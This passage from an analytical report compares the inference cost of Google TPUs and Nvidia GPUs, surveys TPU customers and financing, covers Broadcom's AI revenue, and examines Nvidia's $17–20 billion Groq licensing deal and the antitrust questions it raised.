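| B300 | $2.26 | 8,925 | 7.0 cents | about 2,280 | 27.6 cents |

These costs are low partly because eight of every nine tokens counted are input, which a chip can process in parallel. Counting only the output would multiply every figure by about nine and leave the ranking unchanged.

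At 20 tokens a second per user, the customer's cost is a third lower on Ironwood than on a B200. Nearly all of that saving comes from Ironwood's lower hourly price, because the two chips produce almost the same number of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood produces about 14% fewer tokens than the B200 and is cheaper only because it costs 30% less per hour. Ironwood also takes longer to start responding when the chips are busiest. With 256 requests in progress, the first token took an average of 5.4 seconds on Ironwood, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

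Changing the number format can reverse the result. Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which halves the data it reads for each weight and doubles its peak arithmetic speed. Ironwood has no hardware for them. To match Ironwood at 20 tokens a second per user, a B200 would have to process about 13,400 tokens a second instead of 8,903, a gain of 50%. At 100 tokens a second per user, it would need a gain of only 23%. If 4-bit numbers doubled the B200's output at the slower speed, its cost would fall to 2.7 cents, below Google's own cost for Ironwood. That fits Nvidia's lead in 4-bit, though Ibarra and colleagues note that the model's answers lose some quality in that format.

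Software can also reverse the TPU's cost advantage. In the main test, neither system ran prefill and decode on separate chips or let the model predict several tokens at once. The tools for separating prefill and decode are ready for Nvidia's GPUs, while Google has used the technique internally for years but had not finished a version for customers. When Ibarra and colleagues allowed it only on the GB300 NVL72, that system delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, and the two were close at short and long ones. That comparison used Google's internal cost, and the gap would be about 50% for a customer who pays $1.21 an hour.

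### Nvidia's case

Nvidia argued in April 2026 that buyers focus too much on a chip's hourly price and too little on its output. Its example compares two of its own GPUs running DeepSeek R1. A GB300 costs $2.65 an hour, while an H200, from the older Hopper generation, costs $1.41. But the GB300 produces 6,000 tokens a second and the H200 only 90, so a million tokens cost 12 cents on the GB300 and more than $4 on the H200.

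Nvidia also claims the lowest cost per token in the industry. It puts the GB300 NVL72 at 12.3 cents per million tokens at 116 tokens a second per user, citing results as of April from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. InferenceX had no TPU results until September, so the comparison could not have included TPUs. Ironwood's later result of 18.1 cents at 100 tokens a second is not directly comparable, because it is for a different model and doesn't use the software techniques that Nvidia relies on.

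Nvidia's best argument is that large providers do use those techniques. In February, SemiAnalysis said the most prominent inference services use 4-bit numbers, run prefill and decode separately, and spread experts over many GPUs. With all three combined, it found Nvidia far ahead of AMD, the other large GPU maker, and using the least energy per token. That round did not include TPUs. Still, a test without these methods puts Nvidia at a disadvantage, because its versions are the ones ready for customers. The 8-bit ranking is of little use to a provider that accepts 4-bit quality.

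Rubin can use an even smaller number format, storing each weight as a 3-bit code that selects one of eight values from a table. Each table is shared by 512 weights, so the average is 3.125 bits per weight, including the table. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, would shrink from about 1,490 GB in a 4-bit format to 1,094 GB. The smaller size makes decode faster when the batch is small. Whether the answers stay as good will depend on how well engineers choose the eight values for each model.

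Nvidia also points out that software improvements keep lowering the cost of running GPUs a customer already owns. In October 2025 it reported that they had cut the B200's cost to two cents per million tokens in a SemiAnalysis benchmark. Google's software is also improving quickly, but from a weaker starting point. For models with a single key-value head per chip, a new memory layout doubled the room for KV caches on a TPU and raised throughput by 16.5% under heavy load. But Ibarra and colleagues credit their September results to hundreds of hours of engineering for the test model and others. A model whose dimensions suit the TPU's grid takes weeks to tune, and one that fits badly needs new routines before it can match a GPU. By contrast, the main open-source inference programs usually support a new model on Nvidia's chips the day it is released.

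A GPU's flexibility makes it easier to keep busy, because a company can move the same chips from one job to the next and rent them from many clouds. An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so low use can cancel out a lower hourly cost. On the September figures, Ironwood would lose its advantage over the B200 at 20 tokens a second per user if it were in use for less than two-thirds as many hours as the B200. Anthropic can keep its TPUs busy and write its own routines. A smaller company that changes models often would find both harder, so the hourly saving is worth less to it.

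Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, also raises the standard for TPUs. A Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, nearly three times as much as an Ironwood. CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, tested an early Rubin rack with DeepSeek R1 in 4-bit. From its results, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball calculate that output tokens cost about a third less than on a GB200 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and two-thirds less at 200. Nvidia's own charts show a larger gain because they use GB200 results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. The large cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Google's response to Nvidia on 4-bit numbers is the 8i, but Rubin reached customers first.

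### Why other tests disagree

MLPerf, the best-known industry benchmark for AI hardware, measures speed but does not report prices, so it cannot show which chip is cheaper to run. Two tests that include prices gave opposite results for the TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compares eight v6e chips with two H100 GPUs serving one of Google's open models. Aigazine reports the other test, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran with Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows both results alongside the September test, based on the cost to the customer.

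| Test | Model | Number format | Tokens per second per user | Cheaper chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarra and colleagues | Qwen3.5 397B | 8-bit | 20 | Ironwood, 34% below B200 |
| Ibarra and colleagues | Qwen3.5 397B | 8-bit | 100 | Ironwood, 19% below B200 |
| *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B* | Gemma 4 31B | – | – | TPU v6e, 41% below H100 |
| Artificial Analysis | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 30 | H100, 79% below TPU v6e |

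Much of the disagreement comes from the price of the GPU. In the Gemma test, both systems cost about $22 an hour at Google Cloud's list prices, or $11 for each H100. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, the TPUs produced 1,206 output tokens a second at $4.96 per million, and the GPUs produced 728 at $8.44 per million. Artificial Analysis got a similar figure for the v6e, $5.13, but only $1.06 for the H100. The two tests count tokens differently and use different models, so the similar TPU figures may be a coincidence. But a customer who can rent an H100 for much less than $11 an hour shouldn't expect the saving found in the Gemma test.

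The speed users need can also change the ranking, even among Nvidia's own products. In the September test at 100 tokens a second per user, the B300 cost 24% more per token than the B200. But in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, the B300 is the cheapest Nvidia system for running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, in 4-bit at 200 tokens a second. It costs $1.41 per million tokens, 34% less than the B200, while the GB200 NVL72 costs $5.92. In SemiAnalysis' test of long, multi-step tasks, such as a coding agent's, none of the B200, B300 and GB300 NVL72 could reach 200 tokens a second per user with that model at any price.

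## How far have TPUs and other custom chips spread?

A lower cost per token threatens Nvidia's sales only if companies other than Google can get TPUs in large numbers. Google began taking outside orders for the hardware itself in late 2025. Its first revenue from those sales came in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026). *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs.

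### Anthropic's orders

Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer. It first ordered $10 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom May Become The Biggest Counterbalance To Nvidia*, and a second order raised the total to $21 billion. Anthropic planned to install 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026. BofA Securities estimated 1.1 million TPUs for Anthropic that year, which would mean about 900 watts per chip. That is plausible, since each chip draws roughly 600 watts and needs additional power for cooling, networking and central processors.

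Anthropic's planned TPU capacity for 2027 grew during the year. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expected Anthropic to install more than 3 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that Broadcom put the figure at about 3.5 gigawatts in an April securities filing. By September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan was planning for 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i, with perhaps another 10 in 2028. At 900 watts per chip, 5 gigawatts would be about 5.5 million TPUs for Anthropic alone, though the number will be lower if the 8i draws more power than Ironwood. UBS had forecast just over 5 million for all customers in 2027.

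Anthropic published its contracts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion for Google Cloud. Anthropic also estimated that it might spend another $125–150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Parekh puts the total at roughly $400 billion, about half of all Anthropic's computing commitments.

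That total is an upper estimate, because Anthropic didn't disclose how much of the Google Cloud contract is for TPUs. Without the contract, the total is $286–311 billion, a little over a third of the commitments. An amended filing then raised the minimum owed to Google to $121.3 billion. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has to pay this minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as Google delivers it.

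### Meta, OpenAI and Oracle

Meta's talks with Google have led to TPU use but not, so far, to a large signed contract. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was serving AI models on TPUs in production. Meta runs them with a new version of SGLang, a popular open-source inference program, that works directly with PyTorch. Earlier versions ran on TPUs only through Google's framework, JAX. The new version removes part of the software obstacle that Third Bridge's expert described in February, but each model still needs tuning.

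On 2 December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years from Crux AI, a venture of the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars and would take about three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to rent out in 2027. Meta was also close to a separate agreement with Google Cloud that might be worth about as much. The terms of both deals could still change. The Crux lease would be less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's 5 gigawatts.

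OpenAI would be a more striking customer, because it is one of Nvidia's largest. It rented some TPUs through Google's cloud in 2025, then said it had no current plans to use them. In October 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI now intends to buy them. Parekh notes that OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on tuning its best models for TPUs, in both training and inference. These reports are evidence of interest, but the purchase can't yet be included in an estimate of sales because nobody has published its size or price.

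Oracle announced in the same week that it would offer the TPU 8t and 8i in its cloud from 2027. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) describes this as the first time a rival cloud will carry them.

| Customer | Arrangement | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Racks and leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion of leases | Broadcom is shipping Ironwood |
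| Anthropic | Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion, not all for TPUs | Signed |
| Meta | Lease from Crux AI | About 375 megawatts | In negotiation |
| Meta | Google Cloud | Tens of billions of dollars | In negotiation |
| OpenAI | Purchase from Google | Undisclosed | Reported plan |
| Oracle | TPUs to rent to its own customers | Undisclosed | Announced for 2027 |

### Suppliers' money behind the orders

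The sellers are financing some of this demand. In an agreement worth up to $42 billion, Broadcom accepts notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent on Anthropic's chips, so it is lending Anthropic the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is normally 9% a year and that Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. Epoch AI also describes about $35 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, and says Broadcom would support much of that debt under certain conditions if Anthropic stopped paying.

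Google also helps small cloud companies rent data centres for TPUs. A landlord may doubt that such a company can pay the rent for many years, so Google promises to pay if the tenant can't. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, puts these guarantees at up to $44 billion in July 2026, compared with $6.5 billion the previous September.

Nvidia also uses financing to support demand for its chips. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August it agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Huang wrote at the time that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Orders for both TPUs and Nvidia chips therefore partly reflect who offered better financing, so a large contract is weak evidence that its chip has the lowest cost per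 token.

### Jalapeno and Broadcom's other chips

Broadcom had six custom-chip customers by March 2026. Four of them were Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Next Platform repeats rumours that the other two were ByteDance and Apple.

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, is the most relevant to inference because OpenAI and Broadcom designed it for that purpose. They announced it in June 2026, and Broadcom shipped the first units in the quarter that ended on 2 August. OpenAI should install 1.3 gigawatts of them in 2027 and later more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeno and its successor. The original plan, made in autumn 2025, was to install 10 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*.

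Tan told investors that Jalapeno beats Blackwell on delay, throughput and power, does about as well as Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own models, and runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU. He was promoting his company's product, and a chip built around one customer's models should do best on those models. Half the cost is still believable. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price of a chip and Nvidia keeps 75%, Broadcom's chip would sell for 37.5% less than an Nvidia chip that cost the same to produce. A modest further advantage in output or electricity use would bring the saving to 50%. The comparison with Rubin is harder to judge because Rubin has only just entered service and its software is still improving.

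Meta has its own accelerator, MTIA, for inference and for the recommendation systems that choose what users see. In March Tan denied rumours that the programme was in trouble and said that Meta would scale the next generation to multiple gigawatts. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, reports that Tan again expected production shipments in September. Meta is also negotiating for TPUs and buying GPUs.

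### Trainium and Maia

Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators without Broadcom as the main partner. Amazon's Trainium does inference as well as training. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110.0 billion for computing, but that contract, like the one with Google Cloud, is for a service and doesn't show how many chips are involved.

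In March 2026 Amazon announced that it would pair Trainium with chips from Cerebras, using Trainium for prefill and the Cerebras chip, which has a large SRAM, for decode. This split suits the different demands of the two phases and lets Amazon offer very fast answers without designing its own SRAM chip.

Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 accelerator, an inference chip, in January 2026. The company said the chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using, a comparison Microsoft chose itself. Microsoft remains a large buyer of GPUs.

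### Broadcom's results and the UBS forecast

Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips and networking, so its results are the best regular public record of how custom accelerators are growing. In its latest results, Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for its third quarter. The figures for May 2026 and November 2025 in this table follow from the growth rates it also reported, and the February figure is from The Next Platform.

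| Quarter ending | Broadcom's AI revenue |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| 1 February 2026 | $8.4 billion |
| 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion |
| 1 November 2026 (company forecast) | $21.7 billion |

Custom accelerators brought in $12.2 billion in the August quarter, about 73% of AI revenue, and networking brought in most of the rest. The Next Platform estimates that accelerators and racks together brought in $5.65 billion in the February quarter, so sales of the chips alone more than doubled in six months.

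Arcuri of UBS forecast Broadcom revenue of about $60 billion for the financial year, close to the $58 billion the company now expects. Broadcom will report the final quarter on 9 December. It now expects $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, more than the $106 billion and $150 billion that Arcuri forecast in February. Tan said Broadcom already has the supply to deliver these amounts.

In September he also said he expected to ship about $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, toward roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, or almost $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone would bring in $58 billion in 2027, half of Broadcom's expected AI revenue for the year. The estimate is rough because Broadcom may ship chips well before a customer switches them on.

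UBS's forecast of 3.7 million TPUs for 2026 is harder to check, because neither Google nor Broadcom publishes a count. Epoch AI estimates that the third quarter's TPUs had the computing power of 2 million H100s. Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so that would be about 860,000 chips if all of them were Ironwood, and the estimate for the second quarter implies about half as many. UBS's forecast requires an average of 925,000 a quarter. Shipments could still reach the forecast if the fourth quarter was very strong, or if Broadcom also shipped many older TPUs, which have less computing power per chip.

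### MediaTek and Google's other suppliers

Broadcom's sales are beginning to track TPU sales less closely. Google has been bringing in the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as a second partner for TPUs. In June the bank Macquarie told clients that Tan had conceded losing part of the TPU work, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). In August Google also agreed with Marvell, a Broadcom competitor, to jointly design custom chips for its TPU systems. Hart also mentions a report that Google is working with AMD on designs that combine a central processor with a TPU.

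Morningstar had expected a second supplier and thinks Broadcom will keep most TPU production for at least the next five years because its technology is ahead. Broadcom's agreement with Google to design and supply TPUs runs through 2031 but does not stop Google from giving work to others.

Broadcom's revenue can understate or overstate how well TPUs are doing. A TPU that MediaTek helps produce competes with Nvidia just as much as one from Broadcom but adds nothing to Broadcom's revenue. Jalapeno adds to Broadcom's revenue although it isn't a TPU. Competition between suppliers could also lower the price Google pays, which would reduce what Broadcom earns per chip and make TPUs a more serious rival to GPUs.

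### Market share depends on what analysts count

The table roughly compares Nvidia and Broadcom on several measures, using BofA Securities' February forecasts for 2026. BofA expected Nvidia to sell $295 billion of accelerators and Broadcom about $60 billion. At an average price of $37,500, Nvidia would sell 7.9 million GPUs, compared with 3.5 million TPUs. The computing capacity figures are based on the assumption that every GPU is as fast as one in a GB200 and every TPU is an Ironwood. The electrical power figures are based on BofA's costs per gigawatt. Each percentage is a share of the two companies' combined total, excluding other suppliers.

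| Measure | Custom chips | Nvidia | Custom chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $60 billion | $295 billion | 17% |
| Number of chips | 3.5 million | 7.9 million | 31% |
| Capacity in 8-bit arithmetic | 16 billion trillion operations a second | 39 billion trillion | 29% |
| Capacity in 4-bit arithmetic | 16 billion trillion operations a second | 79 billion trillion | 17% |
| Electrical power | 4.0 gigawatts | 11.8 gigawatts | 25% |

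The sales and power rows cover all Broadcom's accelerators, while the chip and arithmetic rows cover only TPUs. Even so, the differences are large enough to explain why two analysts can disagree about the same year. TPUs look small when measured by sales because they are cheap. They make up a much larger share of installed chips and almost as large a share of 8-bit computing. Their share falls again in 4-bit computing because only Blackwell runs faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit.

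Sales matter to shareholders, but power is the better guide to how much AI infrastructure depends on each company, because it is scarce whichever company's chips use it. However, newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. Morningstar expects custom chips to reach 25% of AI computing eventually, but Broadcom's chips already account for 25% of the power in the table. Probably either Morningstar is measuring something else or BofA's costs per gigawatt make custom chips' share look too large.

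Nobody can calculate from public figures what share of inference tokens each type of chip serves, though that would be the most natural measure. Google's figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 covers its own products and services. Other companies publish different totals, or none, and few say which chips produced them. Tokens also differ in the computation they require, with a small model summarising a search result using much less per token than the largest models. Wheatley writes that Nvidia's GPUs still power most AI workloads, which is very likely correct, but he gives no percentage.

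### Why no public figure isolates inference

Chip companies seldom know what buyers do with their chips. The same GPU or TPU can be used for training in the morning and inference in the afternoon. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software Anthropic has built to assign each job to whichever of its Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia or AMD GPUs suits it best. Anthropic's suppliers would therefore struggle to calculate how much inference their chips do.

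Anthropic's own accounts show that its chip purchases are a poor guide to how much inference it runs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply a higher share for 2025, about 40%, but the two figures come from different methods. An analyst who counted all Anthropic's TPUs as inference chips would overstate its inference by a factor of three or more, although that figure leaves out inference for reinforcement learning, which falls under research.

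Chips that do only inference could eventually make inference revenue easier to count. All of Broadcom's revenue from Jalapeno would be inference revenue, as would Nvidia's from LPX. But Broadcom doesn't report Jalapeno separately, and both chips are too new for their sales to indicate much about the market as a whole.

### Is Nvidia losing business?

Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, reaching $115.8 billion, of which about $107.6 billion came from data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Broadcom's forecast for almost the same three months is $21.7 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

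A year earlier, Nvidia's total revenue was about $57 billion, nearly nine times Broadcom's AI revenue. By the latest quarter it was just over five times as large, and Broadcom's share of the combined figure had risen from 10% to 16%. Custom chips are therefore taking share, but Nvidia still added about $59 billion of quarterly revenue during the year, almost four times the roughly $15 billion that Broadcom added.

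Whether Nvidia has lost any sales depends on what Google and Anthropic would have done without TPUs. If they had bought one GPU at $37,500 for each of 2026's 3.5 million TPUs, Nvidia's sales would have been about $130 billion higher. But Nvidia would have had to produce those GPUs, and the industry is short of advanced chip production capacity, memory and finished data centres. Tan said that demand for Broadcom's chips exceeds its outlook for 2027, and that slow construction and a lack of memory can delay customers' use of the chips they receive. As a supplier, he has an incentive to say that demand exceeds supply, but Ma and Patterson's figures on memory prices and the forecasts of a long HBM shortage support his account.

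In such a market, TPUs take few sales from Nvidia, though they do compete with its GPUs for manufacturing capacity because TSMC makes both. Buyers take whatever chips they can get. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPUs on an enormous scale, but it is not replacing GPUs with TPUs to save money. Between May and October 2026, it also signed for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, all of it on Nvidia GPUs.

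Nvidia's gross margin is a better test of competition from TPUs than its revenue. If customers could easily switch, Nvidia would have to cut prices to keep them, and its margin would fall. It was still 74.8% in the October quarter, so cheaper rival chips have not yet forced a general price cut, though individual customers may have used them to get better terms or more financing from Nvidia. Broadcom's margin, excluding items such as stock-based pay, fell from 78% to 75% in the year to August as custom chips became a larger part of its sales.

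On this evidence, both companies are growing in a market short of supply, and custom chips are growing faster. The shortage hides how strong the competition is. Competition could affect Nvidia's prices more visibly once memory and data centres are plentiful, which will be no earlier than the end of 2027, according to forecasts for HBM. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in 2027 and again in 2028. It also expects Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest users of Nvidia's GPUs, to become its biggest customers for custom accelerators.

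## What did Nvidia get from Groq, and why did it pay $20 billion?

Nvidia obtained Groq's technology and nearly all of its staff without buying the company. It signed the agreement with Groq on 24 December 2025, before Google and Broadcom had won most of the TPU orders they hold today. The announcement included no price and little detail, but Nvidia's later accounts and press reports provide much of the missing information.

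### The terms

Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology, so it can still sell the same rights to others. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, its president, left for Nvidia with other members of the team. Simon Edwards, the finance chief, took over the company. Groq kept GroqCloud, a service through which developers pay to run models on its chips.

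About 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia, according to Axios' *Nvidia deal a big win for Groq employees and investors* (2025). Most shareholders would receive payments based on a $20 billion valuation, about 85% up front and the rest during 2026. Employees who moved would get cash for the shares they had already earned and Nvidia stock for those they had not. The Nvidia stock would vest on a schedule, so an engineer who left early would forfeit whatever had not vested.

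Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive led Groq's last funding round, confirmed the $20 billion price, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal is really about blocking Google's TPU momentum*. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion.

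Unvested staff shares may explain the difference between the $17 billion and $20 billion figures. Accountants normally treat stock that employees must stay to earn as pay rather than part of the purchase price, and $3 billion of it would account for the difference. The Information also raised the possibility in December that the $20 billion includes later payments tied to performance milestones. The $17 billion figure is better documented.

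The price is weak evidence that Nvidia felt threatened, because the premium was smaller than Groq's September valuation of $6.9 billion suggests and Nvidia could easily afford the deal. Reuters reported that, before the deal, investors were interested in funding Groq at a valuation of about $14 billion. Nvidia paid 21% more than that if the price was $17 billion, and 43% more if it was $20 billion. Nvidia earned $43.0 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so $17 billion was about five weeks' profit.

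In its accounts, Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion, about 15% of the price, as developed technology. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that accountants cannot assign to identifiable assets. Goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce and of products that nobody has designed yet, as well as anything the buyer paid just to get the deal done.

The cloud service that Groq kept was a small part of its business. In July 2025 Groq forecast revenue of more than $500 million for the year, including just over $40 million, or about 8%, from that service. By September 2026 Groq was trying to raise $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

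### Why Nvidia took a licence instead of buying the company

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it, and the authorities can sue to block it. A technology licence followed by hiring doesn't normally trigger that process. The Next Web explains that antitrust law is mainly concerned with changes in who controls a company, and licensing out technology doesn't by itself change that.

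Patel and colleagues think a full acquisition would probably have failed an antitrust review, given Nvidia's share of the market. Nvidia had already tried and failed to buy Arm, the British chip designer. The licence also avoided the long wait between signing and closing an acquisition. Nvidia got the designs and the engineers at once, and presented LPX less than three months later.

Other technology companies had used similar arrangements. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* compares the deal with Microsoft's arrangement with the startup Inflection. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, licensed its models and hired most of its staff. The article also quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who considered antitrust the main risk to the Groq deal but wrote that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction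 of competition alive".

On 16 January 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that the agency would investigate deals in which large technology companies hire a startup's staff instead of buying the company. Three Democratic senators then named the Groq deal in a letter urging the FTC and the Justice Department to stop companies from avoiding the usual reviews (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

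On 19 March two of the senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Huang to ask why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. They requested answers by 3 April. Their legal argument relies on a federal anti-avoidance rule, under which the authorities must ignore a deal's structure and judge its substance if the companies chose that structure to escape their duty to notify. Nvidia's motive for choosing a licence therefore matters legally.

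The Justice Department had begun its own inquiry shortly after the deal, though this became public only in September. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times article in which two people familiar with the matter said the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine, but The Next Web thinks it is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web points out that the spokesperson defended the result without explaining the deal's structure.

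Nvidia recorded goodwill from the deal, which American accounting rules allow only when a company acquires a business, not when it just buys a licence. Nvidia therefore treated the deal as an acquisition when it reported to shareholders. Accounting and antitrust law apply different tests, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia broke a rule, but it supports the senators' view that Nvidia effectively acquired Groq.

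The senators' claim about the harm to competition is less well supported. They describe Groq as a cheaper and more efficient alternative to Nvidia, based on an investor's remark from 2024 and Groq's claim on its own website that its chips use as little as a tenth of the energy of GPUs. If Patel and colleagues are right that LPUs on their own cost more per token than GPUs, buyers lost an independent supplier of fast inference, but not a cheap substitute for most GPUs. That loss still matters, because Cerebras was the only other prominent company with a similar design.

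Nvidia also made similar deals with other companies. In September 2025 it had paid more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a startup that makes equipment to connect AI chips, and to hire its chief executive. It later paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff. Together, these deals make it harder for Nvidia to present each one as an isolated commercial choice.

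### Groq's chips before the deal

Groq had sold only one generation of its chip. It published the design in 2020, and GlobalFoundries made the chip on a 14-nanometre process when most competitors were using TSMC's more advanced 7-nanometre process. The older process was good enough to prove the idea, and it let Groq advertise a chip made and packaged entirely in the United States. By 2026 competitors were moving to 3 nanometres. The table follows Patel and colleagues' account.

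| Generation | Manufacturer and process | SRAM | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | 230 MB | 750 | Groq's only product before the deal |
| 2 | Samsung, 4 nm | – | – | Groq never sold it |
| 3 (Groq 3 LPU) | Samsung, 4 nm | 500 MB | 1,200 | Nvidia launched it in March 2026 |
| 4 | TSMC, 3 nm | – | – | In development at Nvidia |

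The second generation failed because its links to other chips could not reach the advertised speed of 112 gigabits a second. Slow links are especially harmful to Groq's approach, which has to spread a model over many chips that constantly exchange results. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight would fill about 610 first-generation chips, or 280 of the third generation. The third generation, which Nvidia's engineers had no part in designing, appears to have fixed the problem.

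Groq's September 2025 funding round raised $750 million and lifted its valuation from $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion. But The Decoder cites a report that Groq cut its 2025 revenue forecast by about three-quarters, which would lower it from $500 million to roughly $125 million. A spokesperson blamed a shortage of data-centre space in a region where Groq had planned to install more chips.

Groq therefore had good reasons to accept an offer. It was still selling a five-year-old chip, and its third generation would need large orders and a lot of capital to succeed, both of which Nvidia could supply. Nvidia's reasons for the deal are harder to establish.

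### Blocking the TPU

The Decoder presents the deal as a move against Google. The timing fits, since Google had begun selling TPUs to outside customers by November. Ross had also helped create the original TPU. TPUs had started to cost Nvidia money, too. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis' report that OpenAI got about 30% off its Nvidia chips by credibly threatening to switch to TPUs or other alternatives. A discount of that size for one very large customer could exceed what Nvidia paid for Groq.

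However, the deal did not stop Google from making or selling TPUs. Ross had left Google about a decade earlier, and the licence covers Groq's inventions, not Google's. OpenAI could still make the same threat after the deal. The LPU also does not compete on the TPU's main advantage, its low cost per token when many users share a chip.

The claim that Nvidia wanted to block the TPU is an inference by outsiders. The Decoder discusses the deal alongside Google's progress but cites no document or person at Nvidia linking the two. Huang publicly maintained that rivals' prices hardly mattered. In 2024 he said of Nvidia's cost of ownership that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough". He was promoting Nvidia's products, so the remark is weak evidence of his private views.

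It is more plausible that TPUs influenced the deal through their speed. If they made Claude and Gemini more responsive, as Reuters suggested, they would have increased OpenAI's demand for chips faster than GPUs. Nvidia could then have been responding to TPUs indirectly, by addressing a complaint from OpenAI, its customer.

### Demand for very fast output

Nvidia's stated reason was speed. In an email to employees in December 2025, Huang wrote that Nvidia would add Groq's "low-latency processors" to its systems "to serve an even broader range of AI inference and real-time workloads". He gave investors the same explanation in February. Groq's announcement said Ross and his colleagues would help "advance and scale the licensed technology". These statements are better evidence than an outsider's guess, but a company under antitrust scrutiny would be unlikely to write that it wanted to remove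 a competitor.

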